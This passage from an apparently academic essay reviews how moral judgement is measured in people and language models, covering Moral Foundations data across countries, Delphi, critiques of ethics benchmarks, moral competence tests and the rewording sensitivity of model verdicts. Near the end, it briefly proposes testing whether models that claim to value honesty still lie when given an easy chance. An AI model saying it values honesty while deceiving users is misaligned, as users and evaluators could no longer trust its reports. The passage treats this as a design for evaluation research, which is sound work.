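A high score would be more convincing if high scorers behaved better. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* cites research that links the higher levels with moral behaviour, but doesn't state how strong the link is. A related measure, moral identity, is how important being moral is to a person's view of themselves. In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, a summary of four studies, it correlated about .17 with generosity, which is roughly 3% of the variance. People with a stronger moral identity also cheated less in all three studies that measured cheating. One donation is a noisy sign of how generous someone usually is, so the true link may be stronger, but predicting a person's conduct from such a score would be risky.

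Some apparent gaps between moral judgement and behaviour arise because researchers apply their own standard of right and wrong. In *Bridging the Divide*, a study of academic cheating, most students judged it morally wrong to copy homework or cheat in a test, but most regarded plagiarism and unpermitted collaboration as breaches of convention. A student who copies a paragraph may therefore be acting consistently with their own moral judgement, even though a lecturer would record the act as immoral. Researchers who want to measure the gap have to ask what each student thinks is wrong, though they still have to set a standard themselves if they want to measure whether students act well.

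### Moral foundations in different countries

Moral Foundations Theory is meant to describe people's moral concerns without ranking them. Its original version proposed five concerns that occur in all cultures to varying degrees: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 items and no wrong answers, so scoring it requires no moral standard. Some items ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. Others ask how much respondents agree with a statement, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

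The questionnaire still has ordinary validity problems. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that five factors described people's answers better than one or two, but that the fit was well below the usual thresholds in every validation study it reviews. A study in 27 societies found that a 20-item version lacked measurement invariance. However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the structure held up in 30 societies. Both findings could be correct, since the same five factors can appear everywhere while particular questions work differently from place to place.

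Atari and colleagues built a questionnaire and tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. It splits fairness into equality, the wish for people to get the same, and proportionality, the wish for people to get what they deserve. If these are separate concerns, people's scores on them should correlate weakly. The average correlation was .21, but it ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. Chance probably exaggerates this difference, since these are the most extreme of 19 results, but their 95% confidence intervals (−.18 to .10 and .36 to .57) are still far apart.

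Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more distinct in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. The correlation behind this suggestion is .40 with a standard error of .32, so it could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that the relation between equality and proportionality varies than it is for any explanation of why it varies.

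The new equality items also show construct underrepresentation. Atari and colleagues describe equality as including equal treatment, equal say and equal opportunity, but all six items concern money, rewards or resources. Someone who cares strongly about equal votes but accepts unequal pay would get a low score. One proportionality item, about being happy when people are recognised on their merits, was more closely related to the authority factor (.40) than to its own (.27).

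Comparisons between countries also need care. For purity, 39.5% of the items' baselines differed between countries, above the usual limit of 25%. The gap between Egypt's average of 4.19 and Ireland's 2.51, on a five-point scale, may therefore partly reflect different ways of understanding the questions. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) also notes that the samples consisted of people educated enough to complete surveys online, who may resemble one another across countries more than their compatriots do.

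A nomological network for morality would have to account for such differences between countries. A correlation of .47 between equality and proportionality across a sample of language models would match the human result in the Emirates but contradict the one in Belgium.

### Delphi and the case against ethics benchmarks

Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to teach a language model everyday moral judgement. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It judged 92.8% of unseen examples from the collection correctly, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the leading models.

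"Correct" here meant agreement with the crowd workers, so the result supports the conclusion that Delphi could predict how similar people would judge similar situations. Jiang and colleagues described it as a model of descriptive ethics and acknowledged its biases and inconsistencies. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, argues that a system which gives moral judgements cannot remain merely descriptive, because it creates and reinforces norms. Delphi's wording matters here, because it gave verdicts such as "It's rude" instead of reporting that most of the people surveyed would call the act rude.

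LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. Part of their argument is about using moral dilemmas as test items. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many utilitarians would act in both cases, while followers of Immanuel Kant would refuse to push anyone. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push. Philosophers designed the pair to bring out the conflict between these judgments, so there is no agreed answer to score against.

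The Moral Machine experiment was an online game that collected people's opinions on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A benchmark could score a car's choices by how closely they match the average opinion. LaCroix and Luccioni give this as an example of a mistake, because it derives what a car ought to do from what people say they would prefer.

They also argue that a benchmark presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false independently of what people think. Philosophers dispute this view, so computer scientists cannot take it for granted. Even if it is true, a model will encounter rare situations that no dataset contains, and a mistake in one of them may do serious harm.

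The argument about dilemmas is sound, but it doesn't rule out testing easier cases. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that moral theories often agree on what to do, and a test could include only cases where they agree. The argument from realism proves less than they claim. No fact independent of human convention makes "colour" the correct spelling, yet schools can test spelling because they state which convention they follow. Similarly, a hospital could test whether a model follows the hospital's code of ethics without deciding whether the code is objectively true. This is close to LaCroix and Luccioni's own recommendation to talk about values instead of ethics and to state whose values they are. Their point about rare situations, which also applies to exams for surgeons, is a good reason not to infer safety from a high score, but not a reason to stop testing.

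### From acceptable answers to relevant reasons

Recent work has moved away from scoring verdicts alone. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most checked whether models matched human judgements of carefully prepared scenarios. Such tests conflate moral performance with moral competence, which Haas and colleagues distinguish in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

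*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) identifies three obstacles to testing moral competence. The first, which the paper calls the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The second is that morality is multidimensional, since many considerations interact and some details are irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, planning a surprise party makes it acceptable to lie to one's spouse, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. The third is that moral standards vary between cultures and fields of work.

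For the facsimile problem, Haas and colleagues propose new questions that models cannot have seen, designed so that the most familiar answer is wrong. For multidimensionality, they would change one detail at a time, some relevant and others not. They would also repeat each question in several wordings and formats. They do not think a clever test can solve the problem of pluralism, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

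This design is a clear improvement on Delphi's, because a model that has only memorised verdicts should fail it. But someone still has to label each detail relevant or irrelevant. The difference between Saturday and Sunday is easy to label. It is harder to label the fact that a person in danger is the decision-maker's sister, because that is a strong reason to help her first under some moral theories and no reason under others. The test items with the least disputed labels may therefore also be the easiest to pass.

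Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored models and people on five skills: identifying relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing missing information. On ready-made scenarios, GPT-4o outscored people on four of the five, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. When Kilov and colleagues buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models scored below people. The writers of the ready-made scenarios had already done part of the models' task by picking out what mattered.

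A later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), had more favourable results. It made morally irrelevant changes to scenarios and asked eight models to list the moral features. The changes affected how many features the models listed but not the overall meaning of the lists. This is good evidence that the models notice moral considerations consistently, but a model could still weigh them differently each time or always leave out the same important one.

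People also disagree about current models because they are assessing different things. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* concludes that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and invites doubters to try one on their own dilemmas. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, does not think current systems have moral competence. A conversation with a model can show that its advice is good, but testing whether that advice depends on the right details requires controlled changes to the dilemma.

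### Do the values survive rewording?

Lin's example of moral preferences reversing when researchers merely relabelled the two options comes from *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which used the Moral Machine dilemmas. Lin adds that judgements also changed when the researchers rephrased the instruction to respond with one word as a polite question. Haas and colleagues cite a case where models gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A forced choice between two options may exaggerate the problem, since a model with nearly equal preferences for both can switch after a tiny change to the prompt. Such switches would still matter to someone who planned to let the model choose.

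Prompt wording also affects how models recognise values in other people's writing. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers asked models which moral foundations a comment expressed. When GPT-4 considered each foundation separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as appeals to authority. When it considered all the foundations at once, it used the authority label far too often, and only 13 to 19% of those labels were right. In a study of a single set of texts, the model used the label 96% more often than people did when the prompt had no worked examples, and 38% less often when it had them. Judgements about care stayed stable. A "moral sensitivity" score that averaged the foundations would hide this difference in stability.

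Researchers can test consistency without deciding which values are right. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' preferences are transitive. For example, a model that ranks care above loyalty and loyalty above authority should also rank care above authority. The test is harder to pass by chance when it includes more values. Three values give three pairs and 2³ = 8 patterns of choice, of which 6 are transitive, so a model that chose at random would pass 75% of the time. Six values give 15 pairs and 32,768 patterns, of which 720 are transitive, so it would pass about 2% of the time. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also tests structural conditions instead of comparing models with people, and concludes that AI agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

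A model can answer consistently without acting consistently, and Lin warns that what a model reports about itself may not predict what it does. In one of his examples, models' scores on personality questionnaires mostly correlated weakly with the personality that users perceived during a task. To test this for honesty, a researcher could give several models a questionnaire about how much they value honesty, then have them answer hundreds of messages like Tom's, some of which give them an easy chance to lie. If the models that claimed to value honesty more lied no less often, the questionnaire would be measuring how models talk about honesty.

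### Three accounts of a moral test

Kane's account deals best with how people use the scores. A high rate of agreement with American adults could justify an app that warns users when a joke may offend other Americans, but not letting a model allocate organs for transplant, which would require evidence about the reasons behind its decisions, their effects on patients and the fairness of the rule. Critics feared that people would take Delphi's verdicts as norms, and that harm also belongs in an argument about use, whether or not one counts consequences as part of validity. Kane's decision step already includes values, so his method allows for a normative premise, but someone still has to defend that premise, however good the data about everything else.

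On the nomological account, a researcher has to choose whose network to use. An average over countries might not describe any of them, as the average correlation of .21 describes neither Belgium nor the Emirates. It would be more informative to choose one population, such as the people who will use the model, and predict that the model will show the relations found there. A match would show that the model's values are organised like that population's, but not that either set of values is good, because a nomological network can also describe a cruel society accurately.

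On Borsboom's account, a valid test needs an attribute that causes the scores. If the test scores agreement with verdicts, that attribute could be knowledge of what people approve of. If it scores sensitivity to reasons, the attribute could be a mechanism that represents who gets hurt and adjusts the verdict accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve moral competence for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others. If they are right and current models have none of these, no score can measure moral competence in them, however good their answers are.

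Researchers could look for the more modest mechanism by weakening a model's representation of harm and checking whether it still distinguishes Maria's party from an affair. If it no longer did, while its other abilities stayed intact, they would have good evidence that this representation causes the verdicts, but not that harm is the right thing to respond to. A model that always favoured its owner's relatives might have an equally clear mechanism, and explaining why a test of that mechanism should not be called a test of morality would require a moral argument.
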